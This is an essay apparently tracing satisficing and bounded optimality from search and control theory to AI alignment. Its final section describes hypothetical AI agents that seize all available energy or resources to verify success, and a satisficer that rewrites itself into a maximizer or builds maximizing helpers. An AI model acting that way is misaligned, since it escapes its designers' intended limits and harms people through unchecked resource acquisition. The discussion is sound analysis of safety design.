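*The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (Hansson and Mayer, 1988; online 2013) describes a general who needs a battle plan. One colonel can produce a brilliant and safe plan in three days, and another can produce a somewhat risky plan in three hours. If both plans were ready, the general would almost certainly take the first. But he has to choose a colonel before either plan exists, and if time is short he should choose the faster one.

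Some search programs guarantee the shortest path to a goal, but the best ones available at the time took hours to solve a fifteen-piece sliding-tile puzzle. Users preferred a slightly longer path that could be found sooner, and researchers called such paths satisficing solutions. Hansson and Mayer replied that if the user's utility function includes computing time, the quick solution may be the optimal one. Stigler had earlier reasoned the same way about shopping, adding the buyer's time to the price of the goods.

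They also found a paradox in trying to guarantee this broader kind of optimality. To check that a solution is the best, an algorithm has to examine alternatives, and the time this takes now counts against the solution. An algorithm that went straight to the same solution without checking would have done better, so checking guarantees that the result is not optimal. This holds even for an agent with unlimited resources, as long as it prefers to use fewer of them.

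The paradox applies to an agent that tries to verify its own optimality while it works. A designer can do the verifying beforehand, and the definition that Russell and Subramanian gave in 1995 makes use of this. It needs four ingredients:

- a machine M, and the set L of all programs that M can run;
- a class C of environments in which the agent might find itself;
- a probability p(E) for each environment E in the class;
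- a utility function U, which gives a score to the whole history of what happens.

Running program l on machine M in environment E produces some history, and V(l, M, E) is the utility of that history. The value of the program over the whole class is the average

V(l, M, C) = Σ p(E) × V(l, M, E), summed over all environments E in C.

A bounded-optimal program is then

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, C), over all programs l in L,

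where "argmax" means the program for which the value is highest.

A perfectly rational agent follows the best possible rule for turning everything it has perceived into an action, whether or not any program can carry out that rule in time. No program on a personal computer can do this for tournament chess. Bounded optimality instead selects the best of the programs the computer can hold. Russell and Subramanian imagined a machine with 8 megabytes of memory, which can hold about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. Most of them don't play legal chess, but at least one must have the highest expected score against human grandmasters under tournament rules. The definition needs no separate penalty for computation time, because a program that takes too long loses on the clock, which lowers its utility.

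Bounded optimality avoids the regress for a related reason. A type II agent has to find the best deliberation for each decision, which itself takes deliberation, whereas a bounded-optimal program only has to run, even if it contains crude rules that it has never evaluated. Russell and Subramanian note that Good's type II rationality and bounded optimality coincide only for an agent designed to make a single decision in a single situation.

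Bounded optimality leaves the optimization to the designer, who also has limited time. Russell and Subramanian wrote that they were "not yet ready to announce" the best chess program for their imaginary computer. So the definition removes the regress from the agent but leaves a version of it for the designer. The designer faces it only once for each design, while a metareasoning agent faces it at every decision.

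### The mail sorter

To show that bounded-optimal programs can be constructed, Russell and Subramanian turned to a much simpler class of problems. Their agent has a set of procedures, each with a known running time and quality, where quality is the expected utility of the action the procedure recommends. The agent runs one or more of them in a fixed order. When time runs out, it takes the action recommended by the highest-quality procedure that has finished.

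The best program depends on what the designer knows about the time constraints. If the deadline is known, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes before it. If there is no deadline but each second of running time reduces the result's value by a fixed amount, the best program is the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting that reduction. If the deadline is random, running several procedures in sequence may be better than running any one of them.

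They give an example with three procedures. The quick one takes 2 seconds and gives an answer of quality 0.2, the middle one takes 5 seconds for quality 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds for quality 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds. The slow procedure alone is worth only 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because it has a 70 percent chance of finishing too late. Running the quick procedure and then the middle one provides an answer of quality 0.2 between 2 and 7 seconds and one of quality 0.5 after that, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. No sequence does better here, though the middle procedure alone does equally well.

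Their larger test was a simulated mail sorter. A camera photographs the zip code on each letter, and a neural network reads it and sends the letter to a bin. The sorter has to deal with each letter before the next one arrives, which happens at a random moment. A correctly sorted letter has a utility of 1, a misdirected one 0, and one sent to the reject bin something in between. Russell and Subramanian assumed that a network running for t seconds reads a zip code correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), and let the designer choose from 40 networks of different speeds. They compared the optimal sequence of networks with the best single network and with two rules of thumb, which pick the network that will finish in time for 50 percent or 90 percent of letters.

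The optimal sequence and the best single network both did best when about six letters arrived per minute. At that rate, the sequence achieved about 7 percent more utility per second than the single network on the same hardware. The sequence starts with a fast network that gives a usable answer early, so fewer letters go to the reject bin when the next letter comes sooner than expected. Its advantage grew when Russell and Subramanian made the arrival times more variable without changing their average. The simulation assumed an accuracy curve, so the 7 percent gain is modest evidence about real machines. But the designers could prove that no other sequence of those networks would do better, a guarantee they could not have had with a rule of thumb.

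The proof requires the designer to know how good each procedure is. Russell and Subramanian therefore considered how a separate learning algorithm could build the procedures and estimate their quality from practice. If each learned procedure is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and each quality estimate is wrong by at most δ, the finished program falls short of the optimum by at most ε + 2δ. An agent that learns while it runs might have to rewrite its own program, and they left that harder case for later work.

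### Deadlines that nobody knows in advance

Strict bounded optimality is fragile, since a small change in the machine can change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian borrowed a remedy from the theory of algorithms, where researchers usually ignore constant differences in speed and compare how running times grow as problems get larger. They call a program asymptotically bounded-optimal if, on a machine some fixed number of times faster, it would match any other program on the original machine. In symbols, there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every level of complexity n greater than n₀,

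V*(l, kM, n, C) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, C).

Here kM is the machine M sped up by a factor of k, and V* is the program's lowest value in any environment of complexity n. They describe a program with this property as "basically along the right lines".

The looser standard lets a designer write a single program for every deadline, using a method Russell and Zilberstein devised in 1991. The designer finds the best program for each deadline of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds, and so on. The agent runs these programs one after another and keeps the best answer so far.

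Suppose the deadline turns out to be 5 seconds. A program written for that deadline could use all 5. The agent is sure to match it once it has completed the 8-second stage, at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds after starting. On a machine four times as fast, this takes at most 3.75 seconds, which meets the deadline. A fourfold speedup is enough for any deadline of t seconds. The first stage long enough to match a program written for t lasts less than 2t seconds, because each stage is twice as long as the one before. All the stages up to and including it take less than twice as long as that stage alone, so less than 4t seconds in total. If the programs in the stages are themselves only asymptotically optimal, the designer has to multiply the 4 by the largest of their constants.

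With the three procedures of the earlier example, the 1-second stage is empty, the 2-second and 4-second stages both run the quick procedure, and the 8-second stage runs the slow one. Running the quick procedure twice wastes time, but on a machine four times as fast, the agent still has an answer of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds, when the best sequence on the original machine has only reached 0.2. In the simulated mail sorter, the doubling program on the faster machine also beat the optimal sequence on the original one at every arrival rate tested.

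The agent still needs a rule for stopping. If a signal announces the deadline, it stops at the signal. If there is no deadline but delay reduces utility, the agent cannot tell from its answers alone when further work is no longer worth the delay. Russell and Subramanian give it a threshold on expected utility, which they call an "aspiration level", Simon's phrase. They set it to the quality that a program designed for that particular loss of utility over time would have reached. The designer calculates this level from an optimal program, whereas Simon's agent sets its own from experience.

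### What these researchers held against satisficing

None of this work disputed Simon's starting point, that real agents have limited time and computing power, but it held that he had given designers too little guidance. Russell and Subramanian granted that his results help to describe actual people and organizations, but found no general framework in them for designing an agent. Theorists had calculated the best aspiration level for certain problems, as Simon did for the house sale, but only for agents that examine options until one meets that level. A designer who can change the whole program can choose from more designs, including sequences like the mail sorter's.

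On his web page *Bounded optimality*, Horvitz likewise contrasts Simon's heuristic approach with the goal of optimizing expected utility within the limits of the hardware. Greenwald and Zilberstein call Simon's definition vague and hard to use as a design principle. A programmer building a satisficer has to decide what counts as good enough and how a computer could measure it. The programmer also has to choose a method of solving the problem, which an aspiration level does not determine, and a way to judge the finished agent. Economists and philosophers had similarly objected that the theory determines neither the threshold nor the choice.

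In 1998 Zilberstein suggested keeping Simon's term "satisficing" but defining it more strictly. In *Satisficing and Bounded Optimality*, a paper for the AAAI symposium *Satisficing Models* held at Stanford that March, he argued that satisficing takes many forms and that bounded optimality is the one that restores a weak kind of optimality. The later tutorial gives bounded optimality as one of several possible readings of satisficing, alongside approximate reasoning, approximate models and optimal metareasoning.

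Whether he was right depends on how broadly one uses the word. The symposium's organizers used it broadly, for approximate models that let agents perform reliably at an acceptable level. In that sense a bounded-optimal agent satisfices, since it often takes an action that is merely acceptable. But Simon's satisficer accepts any option that meets a threshold, while the mail sorter has no threshold and takes the best answer it has when the next letter arrives. Simon's agent can also follow a rule that nobody has shown to be the best, whereas a bounded-optimal agent by definition runs the best program available. The two ideas overlap when the best program uses a threshold.

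### The 100 plans as computing becomes cheaper

The running example shows what bounded optimality does when the objective contains an error. Suppose the agent has to pay a cost of c to learn the score of each of the 100 plans. It decides in advance to examine n different plans at random, and then takes the best of them. The highest of n different numbers drawn from 1 to 100 is 101n/(n + 1) on average, so the agent's expected net value is

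101n/(n + 1) − cn.

Examining the nth plan raises the average score by 101/(n(n + 1)). With a penalty of c = 1 for each plan examined, the agent should examine nine, because the ninth adds about 1.12 and the tenth only about 0.92. It then has a 9 percent chance of finding plan 100, the one with a hidden harm of 1,000. The hundredth plan adds 0.01, so if the penalty is smaller than that, the agent should examine all 100 plans, and it always takes plan 100.

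| Cost per plan, c | Plans examined, n | Mean measured utility | Net of computing cost | Chance of taking plan 100 | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 67.3 | 47.3 | 2% | 20 |
| 1 | 9 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 9% | 90 |
| 0.1 | 31 | 97.8 | 94.7 | 31% | 310 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 100% | 1,000 |

When computing costs 1 per plan, the agent's expected harm is 90, close to the 100 of the quantilizer with q = 0.1. Cheaper computing raises the agent's expected harm to 1,000 but leaves the quantilizer's at 100.

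A designer with more programs to choose from can do better than fixing n in advance. Suppose the agent draws plans one at a time, may draw the same plan twice, and can stop at any point. At c = 1 the best program stops at the first plan that scores 87 or more. (Thresholds on outcomes and on expected utility are again equivalent.) It nets about 86.4 on average, compared with 81.9 for the agent that always examines nine. This bounded-optimal program is a satisficer in Simon's sense, with a threshold the designer derived from the computing penalty c. It chooses plan 100, the harmful one, one time in 14. At c = 0.001 the best threshold is 100, so the satisficer keeps drawing until it finds that plan.

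The theory gives a designer no reason to lower that threshold again, because it assumes that the utility function is correct. Russell and Subramanian treat the function as external to the agent and say that it defines the problem the designer has to solve. Horvitz planned to obtain it from experienced physicians. Hansson and Mayer argued that search programs had the wrong objective, since they minimized the length of a path when a general also cares about danger to civilians and equipment. They proposed asking the user what else mattered, adding it to the utility function and maximizing the result. That helps only with harms that someone remembers to mention. If nobody mentions the harm in plan 100, a bounded-optimal agent avoids the plan only when finding it would take more computation than it was worth, so any mildness the agent shows comes from saving computation.

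## Did anyone before 2005 satisfice because the objective or model might be wrong?

Simon and the AI researchers who followed him justified satisficing as a way to save effort. Between 1984 and 2001, writers on management and engineering gave a reason that would hold even with unlimited computing power, which is that the top-scoring option may rank first because of a scoring error. They were mostly concerned with noisy estimates and inaccurate models of the world, though one group of control engineers also mentioned faulty objectives. None of them had a method that would catch a catastrophe nobody had thought of.

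### Disappointment after decisions

In 1984 J. Richard Harrison and James March, Simon's co-author on the 1958 book *Organizations*, published an article on why decisions often turn out worse than their makers expected. They called the gap between estimate and result "postdecision surprise". In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), Smith and Winkler gave the effect its present name and credited Harrison and March with noticing it.

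Suppose a firm estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, so its errors average zero. But a project is more likely to get picked if its error is positive, so the winner's estimate is too high on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. The winner's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best project, and its true value is no higher. The firm therefore overrates the winner by at least as much as it overrates the truly best project, whose estimate has an average error of zero.

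The effect grows with the number of options. If n options have the same true value, and the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the average overestimate is the expected largest of n standard normal errors:

E(n) = ∫ x × n × Φ(x)^(n−1) × φ(x) dx, over all x,

where φ is the density of the normal curve and Φ(x) is the probability that a single error is below x. The last column below applies this to projects that are all worth $10 million, with a standard deviation of $2 million in the estimates.

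| Options compared | Average overestimate, in standard deviations | Average estimate for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $10.0 million |
| 3 | 0.85 | $11.7 million |
| 10 | 1.54 | $13.1 million |
| 100 | 2.51 | $15.0 million |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | $16.5 million |

The disappointment is greatest when the projects have equal true values. It shrinks if one project is far better than the others, because that project usually has the highest estimate despite the errors. It also shrinks when the estimates share their errors. Suppose a firm misjudges each of two equal projects by 1, up or down with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, and the chosen project is overestimated by 0.5 on average. If the same error affects both estimates, the average overestimate is zero.

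None of this is yet a reason to satisfice, because satisficers can have the same bias. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks 2013) describes it in an agent that accepts a prospect because its estimate exceeds a threshold. Suppose the firm examines its $10 million projects one by one and accepts the first with an estimated value above $12 million, which corresponds to a threshold on expected utility. The accepted project's estimate will average about $13.1 million, so the firm will be as disappointed, on average, as a maximizer comparing ten projects.

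Smith and Winkler proposed correcting the estimates. The firm starts with a prior belief about what such projects are usually worth and moves each estimate towards it, with noisier estimates moving further. Suppose projects are worth $10 million on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million. An estimate of $16 million with a standard error of $4 million falls to $11.2 million, while an estimate of $13 million with a standard error of $1 million falls only to $12.4 million. The firm still maximizes, but it uses the corrected estimates, so it should choose the second project.

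Searching harder is also worthwhile when the errors are of this kind. Suppose the projects' true values vary with a standard deviation of $2 million, and so do the errors in the estimates. Choosing from 100 projects instead of 10 raises the winner's average overestimate, and so the firm's disappointment, from $2.2 million to $3.5 million, but it also raises the winner's average true value from $12.2 million to $13.5 million.

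The opposite happens with the 100 plans. An agent that takes the highest-scoring of n randomly chosen plans overrates its choice by 10n on average, because of plan 100's hidden harm. If harm is subtracted from utility one for one, the choice is worth about −8 on average when the agent examines ten plans and 40.5 when it examines one. These errors don't average out to zero, because hidden harm is never negative. A prior that allowed for rare and enormous harms among the highest scores would lower plan 100's rating, but someone would have to think of such harms first.

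Harrison and March identified a danger in comparing many options, but their account concerns chance errors. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) cited their article on LessWrong before quantilizers existed.

### Ordinal optimization

In 1992 the Harvard control theorist Yu-Chi Ho, with R. S. Sreenivas and Pirooz Vakili, proposed ordinal optimization, a method for choosing among designs that engineers can assess only by simulation, such as layouts for a factory or a communications network. There may be thousands of designs, and each simulation is slow and gives a noisy score. The method relies on the observations that ranking designs is easier than measuring them and that finding one of the top few percent is much easier than finding the best.

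Suppose two designs have true scores of 0 and 1, and each simulation's error has a standard deviation of 1. An engineer who simulates each design once ranks them correctly 76 percent of the time. With ten simulations of each, the ranking is correct about 99 percent of the time, but each average score still has a typical error of 0.32, about a third of the gap between the designs.

Ho called settling for the top few percent "goal softening". The simplest version is the blind pick, in which the engineer selects s of the N designs at random, without looking at them. If g of the designs are good enough, the probability of selecting at least one of them is

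1 − C(N − g, s) / C(N, s),

where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s designs from N. With 100 designs, 20 random picks include at least one of the top 10 with probability 0.905. They include the single best design with probability only 0.2. The engineer can then simulate those 20 thoroughly instead of all 100. A crude model that ranks designs better than chance would improve the odds further.

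When the goal is to find a design in some top percentage, the total number of designs also hardly matters. About 90 random picks have a 99 percent chance of including at least one from the top 5 percent, whether there are ten thousand designs or a billion.

This is a kind of satisficing in which the threshold applies to a design's rank rather than to outcomes or expected utility. It is meant largely to save effort, but it also guards against noise, because an engineer who insisted on the single best design would often be fooled by a lucky simulation. Like quantilization, ordinal optimization aims at a top fraction, but the engineer takes the best design found among the picks, whereas a quantilizer draws at random from its top fraction to limit the expected hidden cost.

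That difference matters for the 100 plans. A random pick of 20 plans includes plan 100 one time in five. An engineer who then ranked the 20 accurately by measured utility would choose plan 100 whenever it was among them, so the expected harm is 200. If the engineer instead used a crude model of measured utility to pick the 20, they would almost certainly include plan 100. The thorough simulation at the end would reveal the problem only if it included the harm that the crude model left out. With enough computing power to examine all 100 plans thoroughly, the engineer would always choose plan 100.

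### Info-gap robust satisficing

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, had a reason to satisfice that doesn't depend on saving effort. In a 2001 book, he presented info-gap decision theory, which is for situations where people have an estimate but no trustworthy probabilities for how wrong it is. He objects to Smith and Winkler's remedy on the same grounds, asking where the necessary probability distributions would come from.

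His agent first sets a minimum acceptable reward, r. It then finds each option's robustness, which is the largest error h for which the option still yields at least r in the worst case within h of the estimate. The agent chooses the option with the greatest robustness, so it satisfices the reward but maximizes the error it can tolerate.

Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior*, illustrates this with a model of a foraging animal that he developed with Yohay Carmel. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an animal has ten hours left to feed and expects 10 units of energy an hour where it is. Another patch promises 13 units an hour, but moving there costs 20 units. Staying should bring 100 units and moving 110, so a maximizer moves. If both hourly rates may fall short of their estimates by a fraction h, the worst cases are

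staying: 100(1 − h), and moving: 130(1 − h) − 20.

If an animal needs 50 units to survive, staying is safe even if the rates are 50 percent lower than estimated, while moving is safe only if they are at most 46 percent lower. The robust satisficer therefore stays. If the animal needs 80 units, staying is safe up to a shortfall of 20 percent and moving is safe up to 23 percent, so it moves. Here the threshold applies to the outcome, and the choice depends on where the animal sets it.

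In Ben-Haim's analysis of gambles, the threshold applies to expected utility. One of his examples is Daniel Ellsberg's experiment with two urns. One urn has 51 black balls and 49 white ones, and the other has 100 balls in an unknown mixture. When drawing a black ball wins $1,000, most people choose the urn with the known mixture, and when the prize is for a white ball, most choose that urn again. Yet someone who thinks the unknown urn has fewer than 51 black balls should expect it to have more than 49 white ones, so an expected utility maximizer would switch urns. Ben-Haim explains the choices as a preference for the urn whose probabilities leave more room for error.

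These are clear cases of satisficing because a model might be wrong. The animal gives up 10 expected units to protect itself against a bad estimate, and would do so even if it could calculate instantly.

But the protection can disappear when the objective is uncertain. Ben-Haim also considers a person who knows the probabilities in two lotteries and is unsure only about the utilities of the prizes. He measures each lottery by its advantage over the other, and an error of a given size can reduce either advantage by the same amount. The lottery with the higher estimated utility can therefore always withstand a larger error, so the robust satisficer makes the same choice as the maximizer.

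Something similar happens with the 100 plans. In Ben-Haim's simplest model for a set of noisy estimates, the robustness of plan k is

(U − r) / s,

where s is a scale for how unreliable that plan's score is. Suppose the agent requires a value of 80 and gives every plan the same scale, s = 1. Plan 90 then has a robustness of 10 and plan 100 a robustness of 20, so the agent takes plan 100. If the designers suspected that plan 100's score was ten times less reliable than the others, its robustness would fall to 2 and the agent would take plan 99. So the method can avoid the harmful plan, but only if the designers have some idea of where their objective is weak. Randomizing doesn't help in this model either, because a mixture of plans is never more robust than the most robust plan in it.

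Ben-Haim argues that robust satisficing is often a better bet than optimizing, because under some conditions the most robust option is also the most likely to meet the requirement. He calls this the proxy property. It holds, for example, if all the errors are normal and each plan's scale s is proportional to its standard deviation. If every plan has the same scale, Plan 100 violates the property, since it is the most robust but is certain to fail once the hidden harm counts.

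Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher at the University of Melbourne, has criticized info-gap theory in a series of papers since 2007. He argues that it is the old max-min rule in new notation, because the agent picks an option and an error size h, assuming the worst model within h. He also argues that the analysis is local, since it starts at the estimate and works outward. Under severe uncertainty, the estimate may be little more than a guess, and an option that is safe near a bad guess may be disastrous under models far from it.

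Ben-Haim and his colleagues reply that the max-min rule requires an analyst to specify the worst case in advance, whereas info-gap theory requires the analyst to specify only a minimum reward. The two methods can therefore lead to different choices. They add that h has no upper limit, so the analysis is not limited to small errors.

Sniedovich is right that the robustness calculation can be rewritten mathematically as a max-min problem. Ben-Haim's reply still identifies a practical difference, because an analyst may know what reward is needed without knowing how bad things could get. But the absence of an upper limit does not answer the objection that the analysis is local. For each option, the calculation stops at the smallest error that causes a failure and ignores how severe failures are beyond that point. An option that misses its target slightly at h = 19 therefore ranks below one that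 leads to catastrophe at h = 21. Someone worried about a rare disaster would want the opposite ranking.

### Satisficing control

Goodrich, Stirling and Frost (1998), in *A Theory of Satisficing Decisions and Control*, come closest to satisficing because the objective might be wrong. Control engineers usually combine everything they want from a controller, such as accuracy and low fuel use, into a single performance index and optimize it. Goodrich and colleagues list several reasons why the optimum may be unattractive. It may be impossible to compute or take too much computation, which was Simon's concern. It may also be hard to justify because it rests on doubtful assumptions, "such as an oversimplified performance metric". That would be a reason to distrust the optimum even if it were easy to compute.

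They adapted their method from epistemic utility theory, a philosophical account of belief that aims at avoiding error rather than finding the truth. An inquirer following that theory keeps every hypothesis whose support is at least as great as the value of rejecting it. Goodrich and colleagues replace hypotheses with actions and give each action two scores. Its accuracy support, A, measures how well it serves the controller's basic goal. Its liability exposure, L, measures its cost in resources, hazards and other burdens, whether or not it achieves the goal. Each score adds up to 1 over all the actions, so that an engineer can compare them. An action u is satisficing if

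A(u) ≥ b × L(u),

where b is the "rejectivity". The threshold applies to the ratio of benefit to cost, rather than to outcomes or expected utility. A higher b rejects more actions.

Suppose a robot can cross a room in four ways:

| Action | Accuracy support | Liability exposure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Walk fast | 0.32 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| Walk slowly | 0.18 | 0.10 | 1.8 |
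| Take a detour | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.2 |

With b = 1, the robot rejects only the sprint, although sprinting has the most accuracy support. With b = 1.7, it keeps only the slow walk.

When several actions remain, any of them is justifiable, but the controller has to pick one. Goodrich and colleagues first drop each action that another beats on one score and at least matches on the other. This removes the detour, because walking slowly has the same liability and more accuracy support. They call the remaining actions "strongly satisficing". The controller can then take the one with the highest A − bL, which is the fast walk when b = 1. That last step is a small optimization, but accuracy and liability stay separate until then.

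They first tested the method on a standard problem with a known optimum, bringing an unstable system to rest while keeping a performance index low. A satisficing controller that looked only one step ahead did about 4 percent worse than the optimal one. They also designed a controller to swing a pendulum on a moving cart from hanging down to standing upright while its mass changed at random, a nonlinear problem of a kind whose optimal solution is generally unknown. The 4 percent figure suggests that the method need not sacrifice much performance, but because it is based on the same index that the optimal controller minimizes, it cannot show how the method performs when that index is wrong.

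Suppose that accuracy support for the 100 plans is proportional to measured utility and that the designers see no difference in liability. Each plan then has a liability of 1/100, and with b = 1 the agent keeps plans 51 to 100. If it picked one of these at random, it would have a 2 percent chance of taking plan 100. But plan 100 has more accuracy support than any other plan and no more liability, so it is the only strongly satisficing plan, and the refinement that made the robot's choice more sensible makes this agent a maximizer.

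If the designers instead know about the harm and assign all the liability to plan 100, the agent rejects it. The method makes engineers consider costs separately from benefits, which may help them notice a hazard that a single index would hide. But the agent can reject an action only for a liability that someone has entered, while a quantilizer can limit expected harm without a list of possible harms if its base distribution is safe. More computing power would not make up for a missing liability, because it would only help the agent find plan 100.

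## Why did AI alignment researchers conclude that satisficers are not safe?

Between 2011 and 2017 a few researchers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, asked whether satisficing would restrain a very capable AI. They had in mind a system that could rewrite its own code, build other agents and control far more resources than a search program or a pendulum controller. They concluded that satisficing allows mild behavior but does not ensure it.

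Alignment researchers used "satisficer" for two designs, which fail for different reasons. The first maximizes expected utility but gains no extra utility from outcomes above a set point. The second accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold.

### Capping the utility

Suppose an AI gets a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, explains in Arbital that the AI might keep working after it has painted one car, even though a second pink car adds no utility. The AI can never be certain that the first car is pink, and its expected utility is the probability of success, so it ranks a plan with a probability of 0.9999 above one with 0.999. If using a little more energy always makes success slightly more likely, the AI will use all the energy it can get.

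Suppose the agent is 99.9 percent sure that it has succeeded, and each further check, with repainting if necessary, halves the remaining risk. The first check adds 0.0005 to its expected utility, and the tenth adds just under 0.000001. The gains shrink but never reach zero, and the agent loses nothing by pursuing them. If the designers subtracted 0.000001 from its utility for each check, it would stop after nine. But they would need a penalty for every resource the agent might use, and they might overlook some.

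Nick Bostrom made the same argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), using the example of an AI that makes paperclips. If its goal is to make at least a million, it keeps making more in case it has fallen short. If the goal is exactly a million, it stops at a million but keeps recounting them, inspects each one for defects, and may build unlimited computing hardware to check its own reasoning. Allowing anything from 999,000 to 1,001,000 doesn't help, because a wider target reduces the chance of failure but never eliminates it. *Superintelligence 12*, a December 2014 reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, applies the argument to a goal of ten paperclips.

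Like Simon's satisficer, the capped agent applies its threshold to outcomes. But Simon's satisficer accepts an action only if every possible outcome is satisfactory, so it would accept nothing if every action could fail. The capped agent takes the action most likely to have a satisfactory outcome, which makes it a maximizer.

The 100 plans show the effect once their results are uncertain. Suppose plan k scores k minus a random shortfall between 0 and 30, and the agent gets a utility of 1 for any score of at least 80. Plan 90 succeeds one time in three and plan 100 two times in three. Plan 100 has the highest chance of success, so the agent takes it, with its hidden harm of 1,000, as an uncapped maximizer would.

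*Paperclips, broad and narrow scope goals, and the over-verification problem*, a later forum post, suggests limiting the goal in time as well as in size. J. Dmitri Gallow had argued that an AI told to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would not stop to hoard resources, since that would delay the milk. The post replies that the AI could deliver the milk first and then convert the earth into computers to confirm the delivery. But if the goal is to deliver the milk within ten minutes, nothing the AI does after those ten minutes can affect whether it succeeds. The post makes a similar argument about a yearly quota of paperclips. Seizing the world's resources for a recount might provoke human resistance, which would endanger next year's quota. Such resistance is more likely than a mistake that thousands of earlier counts had missed.

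A deadline removes the reason to keep checking forever, but within the ten minutes the agent will still take any step that improves its chances. The argument about the yearly quota relies largely on people being able to resist, so it is weakest for the most powerful systems.

### Accepting any plan above a threshold

In the second design, the agent may carry out any plan with an expected utility of at least, say, 0.95. It can paint the car, judge that it has probably succeeded, and stop. Yudkowsky grants that this rule permits mild optimization. But it also permits a plan with a 0.99999999 probability of success, however extreme its methods.

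Bostrom described an AI that stops searching as soon as it finds a plan with a 95 percent chance of producing a million paperclips. A person would think of building a factory, but the first plan that occurs to the AI might be the one that maximizes the probability of success, whatever resources it takes. The AI would correctly judge that plan good enough and have no reason to look for another. Bostrom gave no reason to expect the extreme plan to come first. He claimed only that nothing guarantees a sensible one, and he allowed that there might be better ways to build a satisficer.

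### Armstrong's argument of 2011

Before Bostrom's book, Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) described one way satisficing can lead to extreme behavior. Armstrong considered an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips and whose threshold is an expected utility of 9. The agent is satisfied once it is 90 percent sure it has made ten paperclips, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. It has no need to make more or to keep recounting them, so it avoids the problem with capped utility.

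But if the agent can improve itself, Armstrong argued, it has an extremely easy way to reach its threshold, which is to turn itself into a maximizer. He began with an inequality:

E(U, if agent A maximizes U) ≥ E(U, if agent A satisfices U).

Being a maximizer gives an agent at least as much expected utility as being a satisficer, because a maximizer always makes the choice with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one. This may not hold if other agents punish the agent for being a maximizer.

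If a satisficer has found a strategy that would reach its threshold, becoming a maximizer would reach the threshold too, because a maximizer could carry out the same strategy or a better one. If the strategy is complicated and becoming a maximizer is simple, then becoming a maximizer is the easier option. Armstrong concluded that unless programmers banned every variant of this change, people should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

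The inequality makes becoming a maximizer an acceptable option, but the last step also assumes that the satisficer favors easy options. A satisficer does so only if its designers give it that preference or its search happens to reach easy options first. Many practical agents would favor easy options, since saving effort was the original purpose of satisficing.

One commenter thought the greater danger was a satisficer that leaves its own code unchanged but builds a maximizing helper to gather resources. The helper might keep gathering them after the satisficer had met its goal. Another pointed out that a machine that copies itself while making paperclips could be extremely dangerous even if it isn't a maximizer. A ban on self-modification would therefore not be enough.

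### The game show

A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer has to change to reach its threshold. Sally the Satisficer is on a game show and wants an expected utility of at least 9 paperclips. The show starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, but she gets 10 if she turns those down.

Sally knows that if she wins the toss, she will take the 9, because 9 meets her threshold. Before the toss, her expected utility as a satisficer is therefore

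0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5,

which is too low. As a maximizer, she would refuse the 9 and take the 10, so her expected utility would be

0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9.

Becoming a maximizer meets her threshold and staying as she is does not, so she rewrites herself. Armstrong added the example to his post.

The figure of 8.5 depends on Sally taking the first acceptable offer. After she wins the toss, refusing the 9 is also acceptable, since it leads to 10. If she chose between the two at random, her expected utility before the toss would be 8.75. The example still works because 8.75 is below 9, but her threshold doesn't determine how far below 9 her expected utility is.

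She also has less drastic remedies. Another commenter noted that a satisficer following updateless decision theory, which chooses a complete policy in advance and sticks to it, would simply adopt the policy of refusing the 9. Armstrong inferred that such a satisficer would already behave as a maximizer in many situations. In this game it must do so only because a threshold of 9 is the most that any policy can achieve. If the threshold were 8.8, Sally could plan to refuse the 9 with a probability of 0.6, since

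0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 10) = 8.8.

With a threshold of 8.5 or less, she would have no reason to change anything.

### Replies to Armstrong

Several readers objected that the conclusion depends on the definition of a satisficer. One of them distinguished two ways of setting a limit of 9 paperclips:

min(E[paperclips], 9) and E[min(paperclips, 9)].

The first limits the expected number of paperclips, as Armstrong's threshold does, and the second limits the number that count in each outcome. Suppose a gamble produces 10¹⁰¹ paperclips with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and none otherwise. The expected number is 10, so the gamble meets Armstrong's threshold. An agent of the second kind values the gamble at almost nothing and prefers to make 9 paperclips for certain. It has no reason to start maximizing the uncapped number of paperclips, because it would then take the gamble. If Sally were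 an agent of this kind, 9 and 10 paperclips would be worth the same to her, so she would gain nothing by rewriting herself.

Armstrong answered a related objection by saying that an agent with a limit inside its utility function is already a maximizer with a bounded utility function, and that the remaining dispute was about words. His classification is correct, but the distinction matters in practice. Armstrong's argument doesn't apply to an agent with a capped utility function, but that agent has Bostrom's problem of endless recounting. An agent with a threshold on expected utility can stop counting, but it may turn itself into a maximizer.

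Other readers asked why a satisficer that already expects to meet its threshold would change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would satisfy the agent, while staying a satisficer might not. If staying did satisfy it, he added, the agent would remain as it was and never get anything done. He thereby conceded much of the point, because an agent already above its threshold has no incentive to become a maximizer, although the threshold gives it no incentive to refuse either.

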